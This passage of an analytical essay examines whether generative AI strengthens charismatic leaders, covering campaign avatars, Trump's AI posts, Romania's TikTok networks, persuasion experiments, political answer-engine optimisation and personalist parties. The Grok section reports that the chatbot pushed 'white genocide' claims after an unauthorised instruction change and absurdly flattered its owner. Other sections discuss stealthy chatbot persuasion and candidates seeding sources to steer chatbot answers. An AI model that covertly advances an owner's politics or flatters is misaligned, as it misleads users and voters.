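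Citizen Digital's *How Generative AI is transforming Indonesia's election* quotes a 19-year-old shopkeeper who planned to vote for Prabowo because he was cuddly. The article also reports 19 billion TikTok views for all posts tagged with Prabowo's name, whether or not they showed his cartoon avatar. That total is about 93 views per registered voter, and it doesn't measure how many people saw the avatar or changed their minds.

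Prabowo's political position had also changed since 2019. Widodo, who was still very popular, now favoured him, and Widodo's son was his running mate. Inside Indonesia's *The great rebrand* describes the cartoon as part of a professional campaign that also included choreographed dances. According to Indonesia at Melbourne, Ferdinand "Bongbong" Marcos had won the Philippine presidency in 2022 with a similar appeal to charm over policy. Image generators were not yet in wide use then, and an illustrator could have drawn Prabowo's cartoon without them. AI probably made the makeover cheaper and easier to spread, but it doesn't seem to have been essential.

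The image of a cuddly grandfather also differs from the heroic leader whom followers obey in Weber's account. But the campaign appealed to nationalism as well. At his last big rally, before more than 100,000 people, Prabowo condemned foreign interests and sang nationalist songs. The screen switched between him and his cartoon, according to the political scientist Marcus Mietzner. The cartoon may have made him acceptable to young voters who didn't remember his past, and the nationalism may have kept his older supporters.

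### Trump's images and videos

Trump uses AI to glorify himself and to attack others. Tuquero (2025), in *The AI president*, counted 36 posts using AI on his Truth Social account from his inauguration in January 2025 to late October. Of these, 21 promoted him or his administration, 12 degraded opponents and three supported his policies. The posts showed Trump as the pope and as Superman, and Barack Obama in handcuffs.

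Trump's AI posts then became more frequent. The Irish Times (2026) reports at least 75 in 2026 up to late May, including 57 in the first three weeks of May. They made up only about 3% of his roughly 2,700 posts. It is often unclear who made the images or who posted them. Trump said he had nothing to do with the picture of himself as pope, and an assistant often brings him drafts of posts.

Trump's most-shared AI post in Tuquero's count, with 19,400 reshares, was a fake video attacking the Democratic leaders Hakeem Jeffries and Chuck Schumer. The next, with 14,600, showed him as a gangster in a fedora. Such posts reach many people who don't follow him, because other accounts and the news repeat them. In an October 2025 poll, YouGov found that 22% of Americans followed him on a platform but 28% often saw his posts.

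Most people say they dislike the posts. In another YouGov result, reported in The Hill's *Most Americans share negative view of Trump AI posts*, 70% disapproved of a video in which Trump drops brown sludge on protesters from a jet, while 20% approved. In spring 2026 he posted an image of himself as a Jesus-like figure. Axios' *Poll* (2026) reports that 87% of Americans reacted negatively. So did 80% of his 2024 voters, which is more worrying for a leader trying to inspire devotion.

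People can dislike a post without thinking less of the person who shared it. But Pew Research Center (2026) found that approval of Trump among his 2024 voters had fallen from 95% early in his term to 78%. The AI posts probably did not cause most of this drop, since many Americans were also unhappy about the economy and the war with Iran. He may also have posted more because his ratings were falling. AFP's *'Strategic distraction?' Trump ramps up AI memes ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that analysts saw the posts as an attempt to dominate public attention before the elections.

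The Republican strategist Kevin Madden told Fortune (2026) that the posts can energise Trump's base. That is compatible with the polls, because a leader can lose lukewarm supporters while the rest become more devoted. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happened. The Nightly's *Donald Trump floods Truth Social with AI images* reports that in July 2026 Trump also posted AI images promoting "Trump 2028", although the Constitution does not allow him to be elected a third time. The images might make a third term seem more normal, but there is no evidence yet that they have.

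### A newcomer in Tokyo

Takahiro Anno, a little-known 33-year-old software engineer, ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 as an independent. His campaign built an AI avatar that answered questions day and night on YouTube and by telephone, based on his manifesto, according to *Technical Notes on "AI Anno" in the Tokyo Gubernatorial Election*. He came fifth out of 56 candidates, with more than 150,000 votes.

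That was only about 2% of the total, but earlier fame can't explain it, though it might for Khan or Modi. The attention Anno got for using AI might explain some of it, and later candidates with talking avatars probably won't get as much. Anno also used AI to collect and sort voters' suggestions, which may have won over more people than the avatar's answers did. AI didn't remove the advantage of being well known. The incumbent, Yuriko Koike, released an AI version of herself during the same campaign, as SoraNews24 (2024) reports, and was re-elected with about 2.9 million votes.

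In May 2025 Anno founded a party, Team Mirai, and told The Japan Times (2025) and other reporters that he was making a "baseless, fameless and fundless challenge". He won an upper-house seat that summer, and the party broke through in the lower-house election of February 2026. By then, voters had spent about 8,000 hours with the party's AI interviewer, according to Schneier on Security's *Japan's Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It* (2026). That would be about 48,000 conversations if they typically lasted ten minutes. The interviewer asks people what they think about policy, unlike the persuasive chatbots in experiments. If AI helped Anno, it helped him build a party with other elected members, who could one day replace him.

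### Candidates who lost

Famous examples tend to come from winners, because few people write about the avatar of a candidate who lost badly. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, avoid this problem by including losers. They collected the names of 12,977 American candidates from 2023 to 2025, usually the top two in each race, and ran detection software on the websites, emails and X posts they could find. The software flagged 7.6% of text samples and 6.1% of images as AI-generated.

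Challengers used more AI than incumbents. Incumbents scored 0.014 lower, or about a fifth less, on a 0-to-1 scale for the amount of AI content. American challengers usually lose, so many of the heavier users must have lost. Those losses don't show that AI hurt them, because incumbents have other advantages, and Gueorguieva and colleagues did not test whether AI content won votes. Their study also left out video, which Trump's account uses often.

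Some prominent candidates who used AI have also lost. *Generative AI Misuse* (2024) lists an advertisement by Ron DeSantis that used fake photographs of Trump with the health official Anthony Fauci. DeSantis was running against Trump for the Republican nomination and withdrew after the first contest. In the 2025 race for mayor of New York, Andrew Cuomo's campaign used AI in one video to show him driving a subway train and in another to attack Zohran Mamdani, who won by about nine points. These defeats, like Prabowo's victory, had many causes.

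### Călin Georgescu and TikTok

Georgescu's rise in Romania looks at first like the best example of technology creating a leader. He ran without a party and was a marginal figure until a few weeks before the November 2024 presidential election, but he came first in the opening round. The Constitutional Court annulled the result in December, after the government released intelligence documents about the campaign.

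The evidence for coordinated accounts is strong. Šlerka and Stănoiu (2024) report in *How TikTok Almost Won the Presidency for Romania’s Far-Right Candidate* that the documents describe more than 25,000 TikTok accounts. TikTok reported six covert networks that had worked for several candidates, especially Georgescu. InfoRadar (2025), a Romanian defence ministry site, reports that TikTok removed the largest, which had over 27,000 accounts, only after the first round. VSquare describes one network that relied more on comments than on videos.

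Real people took part too. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate* (2024) found that a Telegram channel supplied thousands of volunteers with ready-made clips, including footage of Georgescu's real public appearances. BROD's *Undermining democracy* (2024) adds that the intelligence services alleged a €1 million campaign, none of it declared in official finance reports.

TikTok's recommendations then spread this material much further. Alliance4Europe's *Georgescu's Unexpected Win* reports that Georgescu's account gained 98 million views between September and 18 November and another 52 million in the following week. The 27,000 accounts would each have had to watch his videos more than 5,000 times to produce all 150 million views. Bots could do that in principle, but most views probably came from people to whom TikTok had recommended him. Nobody can neatly separate the effect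 of the accounts from that of the recommendations, because the accounts' fake engagement prompted TikTok to recommend him.

Generative AI seems to have played a small part, if any. In its summary of the preliminary evidence, *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) lists fake engagement, undisclosed payments to influencers and livestream gifts used to boost political content, but not generative AI. A chatbot may have written some of the comments, but the main methods didn't require one.

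The use of AI was clearer before the rerun in May 2025, from which the authorities had barred Georgescu. Refute, a security company, found about 32,500 TikTok videos with slogans supporting him or another nationalist, George Simion. Some of the videos were AI-generated, according to *Romanian diaspora targeted by large-scale TikTok operation ahead of presidential runoff*. Simion lost the runoff. It is unclear how many votes the 2024 operation won, since many Romanians were angry with the established parties and might have chosen an outsider anyway.

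### Popularity before the tool

Parties have the most reason to clone the voices of leaders who are already popular. PTI's social media chief told reporters that no PTI rally was complete without Khan, and 61% of Pakistanis rated him positively in March 2023, nine months before the first speech in his cloned voice. Leaders with clones would therefore be more popular than leaders without them even if the clones had no effect.

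Comparing the same leader before and after adopting AI avoids that problem. But campaigns usually introduce a new tool just before an election, when they are also spending more, making alliances and getting more coverage, so the tool's effect is hard to isolate. A party could learn more by sending a randomly chosen half of its contacts a message in the leader's cloned voice, and the other half the same words in a stranger's voice. Surveying both groups afterwards would show how much the leader's voice added. No leader discussed here appears to have published such a test.

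AI could most plausibly build a leader's personal power by extending the leader's presence. The leader can keep in touch with followers when opponents block the usual channels, and reach new voters without help from local politicians. This probably helps someone who already has a following, like Khan, more than a newcomer like Anno, who first has to give people a reason to listen.

Glorifying leaders could deepen the devotion of people who already believe in them, an effect that polls about a single image would not detect. But the reaction to Trump's Jesus image suggests that glorification can also embarrass supporters. Prabowo's cartoon carried less risk because it only presented him as likeable.

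Attacks seem the least likely to build a personal following, because they can help anyone who opposes the target. Father Coughlin's attacks on Roosevelt, for example, helped the Republicans. An attack could help a leader more directly in a contest within a party, where there may be only one serious rival, although DeSantis tried this against Trump and failed.

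## Who gains when every side has the same tools?

Most leaders who use AI have rivals who can get similar software. In Tokyo, Koike released an AI version of herself while running against Anno. If every campaign has a good chatbot, the advantage goes to whoever has something else that rivals lack.

Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that AI out-persuades expert humans, describe four ways AI persuasion could change who has influence. Two would concentrate it. The richest companies, campaigns and governments could get the best systems and replace their professional persuaders with them. If all campaigns have equally good systems, power could instead move to the companies that supply them, because a supplier can decide which positions its models will argue for. The other two would spread influence more widely. Cheap advocacy could help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents,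 and citizens could become better informed, since AI persuades largely by supplying information.

More than one of these could happen at once, and none of them depends on charisma. The first would help a leader who is rich or in office. The second would help a leader only if he owned an AI company or had the support of someone who did. The third would help an outsider.

### When both sides have a chatbot

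Suppose two candidates each have a chatbot, and that their effects simply cancel out:

net shift = (effect of A's chatbot × share of voters it reaches) − (effect of B's chatbot × share of voters it reaches)

The table starts from an effect of five points on a 0–100 scale, about what each candidate's chatbot achieved in Canada and Poland.

| Situation | Calculation | Net shift toward A |
|---|---|---|
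| Equal chatbots, equal reach | 5 × 10% − 5 × 10% | 0 |
| A's chatbot is 60% more persuasive | 8 × 10% − 5 × 10% | 0.3 points |
| A reaches five times as many voters | 5 × 50% − 5 × 10% | 2 points |

The most persuasive model that Chen and colleagues tested in November 2025 was about 60% more persuasive than the least. Hackenburg and colleagues note that, for digital content in general, exposure varies far more than persuasiveness. A leader whom many people want to hear therefore gains more than one who merely has the better model.

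The calculation assumes that a voter who hears both sides ends up with the view they started with. The experiments above didn't test this, because each conversation presented only one side's case. The calculation also covers only voters who could go either way. If each chatbot mainly makes its own leader's supporters more devoted, the effects don't cancel, and two rival leaders could both become stronger within their own parties.

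### Eloquence and trust

One argument is that AI makes personal charisma less valuable. Rivals couldn't easily buy a politician's skill at arguing, but now even a dull candidate can use a chatbot that out-argues a world champion debater, at least in writing. In the same experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found little benefit from some of the softer skills that people associate with charisma. Human persuaders said they relied more on stories, the other person's values or sympathetic listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the ones built on information.

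The opposite view is that when everyone has good arguments, voters pay more attention to who is making them. Suppose voters score two candidates on eloquence and trust, then add up the scores. Anna gets 9 for eloquence and 5 for trust, and Ben gets 6 and 7, so Anna wins 14 to 13. If AI raises both to 10 for eloquence, Ben wins 17 to 15. He wins even though voters trust him no more than before, because trust is now the only difference between the candidates.

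These arguments are compatible because they concern different parts of charisma. AI makes eloquent messages easy to produce, but the charisma that Weber described depends on followers' belief in a person, and AI can't produce that belief for every candidate. So AI probably makes speaking skill less valuable and an existing following more valuable.

The evidence for the second half of that claim is thin, because the human persuaders in those experiments were strangers to the participants. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research finding that labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive, and other research finding that political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text. A human face or voice alone doesn't seem to make an argument much more persuasive. If leaders keep an advantage over chatbots, it would have to come from what followers already believe about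 those leaders.

Voters can trust a party, a newspaper, a trade union or a friend as well as a leader. Where people trust a party more than its leader, AI tools that supply eloquence could help the party win with an unremarkable leader. A candidate's own fame should matter more in primaries, as it seems to have for Reagan.

### The superstar model without a scarce channel

In Rosen's superstar model, a slightly better performer takes most of the market when she can reach everyone cheaply and audiences won't accept substitutes. AI narrows the gap in quality between politicians, because weaker speakers can use it to argue better. But it also lets a famous leader hold a separate conversation with every supporter at once, which no broadcaster could do. And a supporter who wants to talk to Modi won't accept an opponent's chatbot as a substitute, even if it is better informed.

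Voters' limited attention strengthens the second effect. Any campaign can run a million conversations, but few voters want to talk to a dozen candidates' chatbots, so they will probably choose one whose name they know. This is close to Adler's theory, in which stars succeed because people have already heard of them. On this model, AI should make candidates more equal in their ability to argue, but not in the attention they get.

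The comparison with broadcasting also depends on which kind of AI one means:

| | Radio or television with few channels | A campaign's own chatbot | An assistant that voters already use |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is scarce | Airtime | Voters' attention | Influence over the answers |
| Who can shut a politician out | The government or station owners | Phone networks and online platforms | The AI company |
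| Who is best placed to gain | Whoever gets airtime | Well-known or well-funded candidates | The company, and whoever can shape its sources |

A campaign can't easily monopolise influence with its own chatbot, because rivals can copy it. Popular assistants are more like broadcast channels, since a few companies control the answers that very large numbers of people get. But voters ask their own questions, and most of the assistants' information about politicians comes from sources the companies didn't write.

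### Candidates who write for chatbots

In 2026 American candidates began trying to influence the sources chatbots draw on, a practice known in the business as answer engine optimisation or generative engine optimisation. Early chatbots answered only from their training data, but current ones also search the web, so a new page can quickly change an answer. The company Caucus AI added information to Wikipedia and found that it reached a chatbot's answers in about 12 minutes, according to The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026).

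Dustin Lloyd, a Democrat running for Missouri's state legislature, used a tool called CampSight to see what chatbots told voters about him. When someone asked a chatbot whom to support in the primary, it recommended his opponent, Tanya Lakins, for her focus on small businesses. Lloyd shared that focus, so he added questions and answers about himself to his website. The chatbot then recommended him. This was only one comparison, and chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, so the change may have been partly due to chance. Lakins could also have reversed the result by updating her own site.

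Other candidates needed to make their race visible to chatbots. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a man running for the board of the Denver area's transit district, an office that chatbots didn't seem to recognise. He got profiles for himself and his opponents on the election website Ballotpedia so that the site would list the race. The listing helped his opponents and the voters as much as it helped him.

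Rich campaigns can do much more to influence what chatbots say. *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, an October 2026 Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post, describes a pitch from a firm called Visigent to Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. Visigent proposed hundreds of policy pages written for chatbots, along with Reddit posts and paid placements on websites that chatbots often cite. It would then track the chatbots' answers and keep changing the material until the answers matched his platform. His campaign did not respond to Reuters, so it is unclear whether it accepted. Fees in the industry run from hundreds of dollars a month for simple monitoring to tens of thousands for consulting and media.

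These methods should help obscure candidates most. A newcomer's own website may be most of what a chatbot can find about them, whereas a few hundred new pages about Trump would be a tiny share of what has been written about him. Petrova and colleagues found something similar on Twitter, where opening an account brought in donations for newcomers but not for experienced politicians.

However, a politician with a long record gives a chatbot more to describe. *How AI Candidate Comparisons Hurt Democratic Challengers* (Labandibar, 2026) gives an example from Ohio, where ChatGPT offered a neutral comparison, then listed the incumbent's committees and achievements and noted that the challenger had no record in Congress. Labandibar volunteers to help candidates become more visible to chatbots, and her account is not a systematic test. But if the pattern is common, chatbots would favour incumbents,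 whether or not they are charismatic.

A striking message may still get through sometimes. When Caucus AI asked three chatbots about Mary Peltola, a candidate for the Senate in Alaska, all three quoted her slogan, "Fish. Family. Freedom." The slogan is a list of three, which is one of Antonakis's charismatic tactics. But one slogan is very little evidence that chatbots favour charisma, and a founder of Caucus AI told The New York Times that the company doesn't yet know why some messages spread this way.

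Estimates of how many voters these efforts could reach vary widely. In July, Caucus AI estimated that at least 16 million voters had gotten election information from AI, about 7% of those eligible. In October, the head of the National Conference on Citizenship told Reuters that about 25% had asked a chatbot about a candidate while deciding how to vote. A Pew survey from earlier in the year, cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), found that about half of American adults used chatbots and about 42% of those users searched for information with them. That is only about a fifth of all adults, which is hard to reconcile with the 25% figure. Use may have grown before the election, or the surveys may have asked about different things.

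### Musk and Grok

The owner of a popular chatbot can change the chatbot itself instead of planting pages on the web to influence it. The obvious example is Elon Musk, who has a huge personal following. His company xAI developed Grok, and he controls the social network X, where many people use it. Officials have appealed to him personally when Grok has made errors. In August 2024, after Grok gave out false information about the presidential election, five US states sent him an open letter urging him to fix it, according to AFP's *X's AI chatbot spread election misinformation, US officials say* (2024).

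In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted, echoing claims made by Musk, who grew up there. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Whoever made it, that single edit changed what Grok told a great many people, though it was so clumsy that users noticed almost at once.

The evidence on how Grok treats Musk himself is mixed. In July 2025 the programmer Simon Willison and others found that Grok sometimes searched for Musk's posts before giving its opinion on Israel and the Palestinians. Willison saw nothing in its instructions that told it to. Later, for a time, Grok flattered Musk absurdly, calling him more brilliant than Isaac Newton and a better role model than Jesus (InternetUA, *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити*, 2026). But in November 2026 it criticised him for associating with a Nazi on X (Landymore,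 *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi*, 2026).

Journalists reported these episodes because they were strange, so the episodes don't show how Grok usually answers questions about Musk. A better test would repeatedly ask Grok and its competitors the same questions about Musk and several comparable businesspeople. The episodes do suggest that an owner's control is imperfect, since Musk presumably wanted neither the criticism nor the ridicule that followed the praise.

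An owner who pushed harder would also risk losing users, because the open persuasion that changes minds is also the kind people are most likely to notice and dislike. In the field experiment on universal basic income, people found the stealthy assistant only slightly more biased than an ordinary one, but they rated the chatbot that argued openly 1.28 SD more biased than one that chatted about autumn. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* describes an extra check in which the researchers generated openly persuasive replies to messages from real users. A model that predicts what users like scored these replies 0.41 SD lower than the subtle ones.

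Dissatisfied users can switch to another AI assistant, whereas Germans who disliked Nazi radio in 1933 had no rival German station. An assistant's owner could come close to the Nazis' control over radio only if that assistant had most of the market, or if the government made all assistants promote the same political views.

An owner doesn't need charisma to have this kind of influence. An unknown executive could change a chatbot's instructions just as well as Musk could. This influence would become personal political power if the owner ran for office, as Berlusconi did, or used the chatbot to help a particular leader. Musk can't become president because he was not born an American citizen, but he could favour someone who can.

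### Warning people that a chatbot is biased

Rivals who can't match a chatbot's reach can still attack its credibility. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested how much such attacks help. The study ran in December 2025 and January 2026 with 2,144 Americans who disagreed with mainstream economists on at least one of six questions, such as whether rent control improves the supply of affordable housing.

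1. Participants rated how strongly they held the mistaken view, on a scale from 0 to 4.
2. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four groups. The first saw no warning. The second read that AI systems in general may be biased. The third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. The fourth read the same text, along with facts about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi, whichever the participant was likely to oppose.
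3. Everyone had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which argued for the economists' view.
4. Participants then rated their view again.

| Warning | Average fall in the mistaken view | Loss of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 points | |
| ChatGPT leans toward the other party | 0.93 points | 23% |
| The same, with Altman's politics | 0.86 points | 28% |

The unwarned group's views changed by 1.20, compared with 0.86 for the group given the strongest warning, a loss of (1.20 − 0.86) / 1.20, or about 28%, with a plausible range of 16% to 40%. The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%. The general warning had no detectable effect, so people seem to have cared more about which side ChatGPT favoured than about whether it was biased.

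The material about Altman had little detectable added effect, since the ranges for the two partisan warnings overlap heavily. An owner's politics may therefore do less damage than a plain claim that the chatbot belongs to the other side. But Altman is less divisive than Musk, so the result might be different for Grok.

In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, people who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, although the researchers had expected that warned people might stop paying attention. These participants were also less willing to let AI challenge their views again. Even so, almost three-quarters of the persuasive effect remained. If a leader's official chatbot lost the same share of its effect among opponents, a five-point effect would shrink to about 3.6 points.

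Such warnings may work better when they come from a leader. The warnings in the experiment had no named source. Trump has often called AI "woke", and in 2025 he issued an order against "woke AI" in the federal government. His supporters trust him, so his attacks might do more to protect them from a chatbot's arguments, although the experiment didn't test this. Among participants who saw no warning, Republicans were already more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. By attacking AI as biased, a trusted leader could limit how far it persuades his followers, even if he never uses it himself.

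### Do chatbots weaken populists?

The philosopher Dan Williams thinks ordinary use of chatbots will work against populists. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes the main claim of Williams's March 2026 essay, *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*: "LLMs are a technocratising force. They shift influence back towards expert opinion."

Williams argues that social media helped populists by giving a large audience to views that elites rejected and making it easier for people to organise around them, according to a summary by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya. He says chatbots do the opposite, because their answers lean heavily toward expert opinion. He expects them to convey it better than human experts do, since a chatbot can draw on a wide range of knowledge to answer each person's questions. He also notes that companies designed chatbots this way to make money,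 according to Hvylya, rather than out of any political ideal. Presumably customers pay for answers that are right.

John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* made a similar case later that month, using American survey data. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), he compares chatbots to radio and television, whose high entry costs favoured elites and experts. But high entry costs favour whoever controls the medium. In Germany, they kept Hitler off the radio until he became chancellor and his opponents off it afterwards.

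A post on the blog From Arse to Elbow (2026) questions whether any medium has a built-in effect on what people believe. That doubt seems right for chatbots. The chatbot in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment moved people toward economists' views because the researchers told it to. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which chatbots talked people out of conspiracy theories and others in which they talked people into them. Whether a chatbot moves people toward expert views depends on the company's choices, and the Grok episodes show that those choices can change overnight. Williams's point about money still gives some reason to expect most companies to keep their chatbots accurate, at least while customers can leave and governments don't interfere.

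Chatbots can give voters false information even when nobody interferes with them. Before Scotland's election in May 2026, the think tank Demos found errors in more than a third of chatbots' answers about the vote, including invented candidates and scandals. However, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found that talking to a chatbot taught people about as much about politics as searching the web themselves. That is reassuring, but it also suggests that chatbots inform people no better than the search engines they may replace.

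Weakening populists would not necessarily weaken charismatic leaders, because a leader can inspire devotion while agreeing with experts, and some experts have personal followings. Page (2026), in *Power to the laypeople!*, gives the example of Didier Raoult, a French scientist who became famous in 2020 by declaring with complete confidence that hydroxychloroquine could treat COVID-19. Page expects AI to reduce experts' authority by letting laypeople check what they say. This seems to conflict with Williams's view, but both could be right if chatbots strengthen the consensus among experts and weaken individual experts who rely on their status.

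Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, suggests that citizens could use AI to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements. This now takes time and skill. Easier checking would do the most harm to leaders who rely on bold claims and often change position.

But followers have to want to check a leader's claims. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that AI will mostly reinforce people's existing habits, and that most people will keep following little political news. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a leader is telling the truth may already have begun to doubt him.

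## How does popular support become lasting personal power?

A popular leader can't dismiss a judge or rewrite a constitution alone. Legislators have to vote for it, officials have to carry it out, and the police and army have to let it happen. So even if AI persuasion won a leader millions of new supporters, his power would still depend on whether these other people cooperated.

Democracies now fall more often to power grabs by elected leaders than to coups. In the 2010s, such power grabs caused 64% of democratic breakdowns and coups caused the other 36%, according to *Democracy under Threat* (2023), from the think tank CNAS.

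### Five steps to personal rule

Many of these leaders start by taking control of a party. After Viktor Orbán lost Hungary's 2002 election, he changed the rules of his party, Fidesz, to give himself control over the choice of local leaders, all parliamentary candidates and the head of its parliamentary group. This required little public persuasion, because the people who had to agree were already in the party. In El Salvador, Nayib Bukele founded his own party, Nuevas Ideas. His childhood friend ran it at first, and later his cousin did.

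Persuasion matters much more where ordinary members choose the leader. *Personality Goes a Long Way* describes Jeremy Corbyn's 2015 election as leader of Britain's Labour Party as partly a grassroots revolt against candidates backed by the party mainstream. He won with about 250,000 votes, while Labour had received more than nine million in that year's general election. Corbyn didn't threaten democracy, but his victory shows how few people a leader may need to win over to take control of a large party. Using AI to persuade party members could therefore bring a leader more power per person persuaded than using it on the whole electorate.

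The second step, winning a national election, does require public support. Electoral rules determine how much power that support brings. In 2010 Fidesz and its allies won about 53% of the vote but 263 of 386 seats, only five more than they needed for a two-thirds majority. That majority let Orbán change the constitution. Persuasion that moves a few votes may be most dangerous near a threshold like this. Hungarians also had good reasons to reject the Socialist government, so the 2010 result doesn't show the effect of persuasion alone.

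Next, the leader fills important posts with loyalists. A president or prime minister can make many appointments without asking voters, so whether the party objects matters far more than whether the public is persuaded. Li and Wright (2023), in *How Personalist Parties Undermine State Capacity in Democracies*, argue that parties built around a leader are less likely to stop him from undermining impartial administration, because their senior members' careers depend on him. The political scientist Erica Frantz saw Trump's 2025 cabinet nominations of people without relevant experience as a test of this. In the Kettering Foundation's *Why Democracies Unravel Under Leaders Like Trump*, she says Republican leaders failed to stand up to him.

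Popular leaders usually try to control the courts and the media next. Bukele won the presidency in 2019, but he could not change the judiciary until his party won the legislative elections two years later. The new legislature dismissed the country's top constitutional judges and lowered the retirement age for others, which let him replace opponents with allies. His popularity won him the legislature and made resistance riskier for other politicians. But he needed legislators' votes for each change, and he did not have to persuade the public that each one was legal.

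The last step is to remove the limits on holding office. El Salvador's constitution barred Bukele from serving two terms in a row, but the new judges ruled that he could run again. He won about 85% of the vote in 2024, and in 2025 the legislature abolished presidential term limits. Much of his popularity came from a sharp fall in gang violence, so persuasion was not its only source.

A leader can sometimes get past a term limit even after failing to persuade the public. In 2016, Bolivian voters rejected a constitutional change that would have let President Evo Morales run for a fourth term, but the courts allowed him to run anyway. After a disputed election in 2019, he resigned amid mass protests and pressure from the army. Without public support, a leader who gets past a term limit may still find it hard to stay in power.

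### Parties built around a leader

In *The Origins of Elected Strongmen*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2023) argue that whether an elected leader can turn popular support into lasting personal power depends largely on his party. They call a party "personalist" if it exists mainly to advance its leader's career rather than a set of policies. Such a party, they argue, has neither the incentive nor the capacity to restrain its leader. Its senior members would have no political future without him and tend to have little experience of working together, and the party often has few local branches from which anyone could organise a revolt.

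The researchers needed a measure that did not simply relabel leaders who had already damaged democracy. *Personalism in Democracies* (2021) describes their index, which uses ten indicators and covers the world's democracies from 1991 to 2020. Eight indicators concern the leader's history before taking office, such as whether he created the party, how long he had belonged to it and whether he had held local or national posts for it. The other two are expert ratings of how far the party serves one person's will and how far the government portrays its leader as having extraordinary personal qualities or skills.

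That last indicator is close to Weber's idea of charisma, but the index does not depend on it. Frantz and colleagues recalculated the scores ten times, leaving out a different indicator each time, and the new scores always had a correlation above 0.95 with the originals. The index therefore mainly measures a leader's hold over the party. In Venezuela, Hugo Chávez scored 2.55, while Carlos Andrés Pérez, who came from a long-established party, scored −1.34.

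The simplest comparison is between leaders who created their own party and leaders chosen by an existing party. In the table, erosion means that a country's democracy score fell at least 10% below the level the leader inherited.

| | Created their own party | Chosen by an existing party |
|---|---|---|
| Share of leaders who eroded democracy | 8.9% | 2.9% |
| Share in office when democracy collapsed | 12.5% | 3.9% |

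Creating a party is a warning sign, but seven out of eight leaders who did so were not in office during a collapse. Some of the collapses were military coups, in which the leader may have been the victim.

Weak democracies may be more likely both to elect personalist leaders and to fail, so Frantz and colleagues compared more and less personalist leaders within the same country, adjusting for how democratic it was and how well established its parties were when each leader took power. The estimated chance of democratic erosion in a given year rose from just over 1% for leaders with low personalism scores to about 2.2% for those with high scores. This is a large relative increase, but only 27 leaders in the dataset eroded democracy. The comparison also can't rule out that a public fed up with politics both elects outsiders and tolerates their power grabs.

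France is the main exception. Emmanuel Macron created a party to win the presidency in 2017, and French democracy did not break down. In Democracy Paradox's *Erica Frantz Says Personality Parties are Democracies' Latest Threat* (2026), Frantz suggests this may be because he appointed people with relevant experience, whose careers did not depend entirely on him.

Frantz and colleagues conclude that illiberal leaders' parties explain democratic collapse better than mass support for those leaders does. They think some of that support results from democratic decline. Leaders divide society further once in office, and when senior party members defend an attack on the courts, ordinary supporters take it as a sign that nothing is wrong. If this is right, a leader may not need an AI system to persuade his followers that he is protecting democracy, because politicians they already trust will persuade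 them.

However, the data include only leaders who had already reached office. They can't show how far persuasion helped those leaders get there, or how many others failed because they couldn't win enough votes.

### Are new media to blame?

The 2021 report concludes that "new technologies and digital tools" are helping personalist politics to spread. The researchers measured digital repression, not the effects of social media campaigns. Digital repression here means how far governments monitor, censor or shut down the internet and social media, or replace platforms with ones they control. Where it was higher, personalism tended to be higher the following year. The researchers found no evidence that personalism led to more digital repression.

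The result therefore concerns silencing critics more than persuading voters. It also relies on the two expert ratings, because a leader's history before taking office is fixed and only the ratings can change his score while he is in power. This is a weakness because, as Frantz and colleagues warn, experts may take propaganda and digital repression into account when they rate how a government portrays its leader.

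Frantz suspects that new media have helped leaders do without strong parties. A candidate for national office used to need local branches to win support around the country, but now he can build a following on social media and create a party to get on the ballot. She told Democracy Paradox that this was her "hunch" and that she knew of no research testing it for parties. Another explanation she mentions is that voters have lost faith in the established parties. In El Salvador, two parties had dominated politics for decades without controlling crime.

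AI could further reduce a leader's need for a party, since a chatbot can answer voters' questions and software can write leaflets or draft policies. Gerbaudo's argument about digital parties suggests this might matter because a leader who needs fewer organisers has fewer people able to mount a challenge to him. But the evidence on persuasion doesn't test this prediction about how AI would change parties.

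### When party leaders kept demagogues out

In *How Democracies Die* (2018), the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt argue that parties protected American democracy by acting as gatekeepers. The country always had popular demagogues. Father Coughlin, Senator Huey Long and Governor George Wallace all had large followings, and the carmaker Henry Ford considered running for president in 1924. But until 1968, party leaders largely controlled presidential nominations, and they were unlikely to pick a man they distrusted, however popular he was.

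Reforms that took effect in 1972 let primary voters choose most convention delegates. Levitsky and Ziblatt argue that party insiders still had some influence, because candidates needed their money, endorsements and help with the press. By 2016, outside donors and new media had weakened that influence, and Trump won the nomination although few senior Republicans had endorsed him.

They also describe established politicians who helped popular outsiders gain power. Papen helped make Hitler chancellor because he thought he could control him. In Venezuela, Rafael Caldera revived his career by speaking sympathetically about the failed coup that Chávez led in 1992. After winning the presidency, Caldera dropped the charges against Chávez, who succeeded him in 1999. Both Papen and Caldera wanted to benefit from someone else's popularity.

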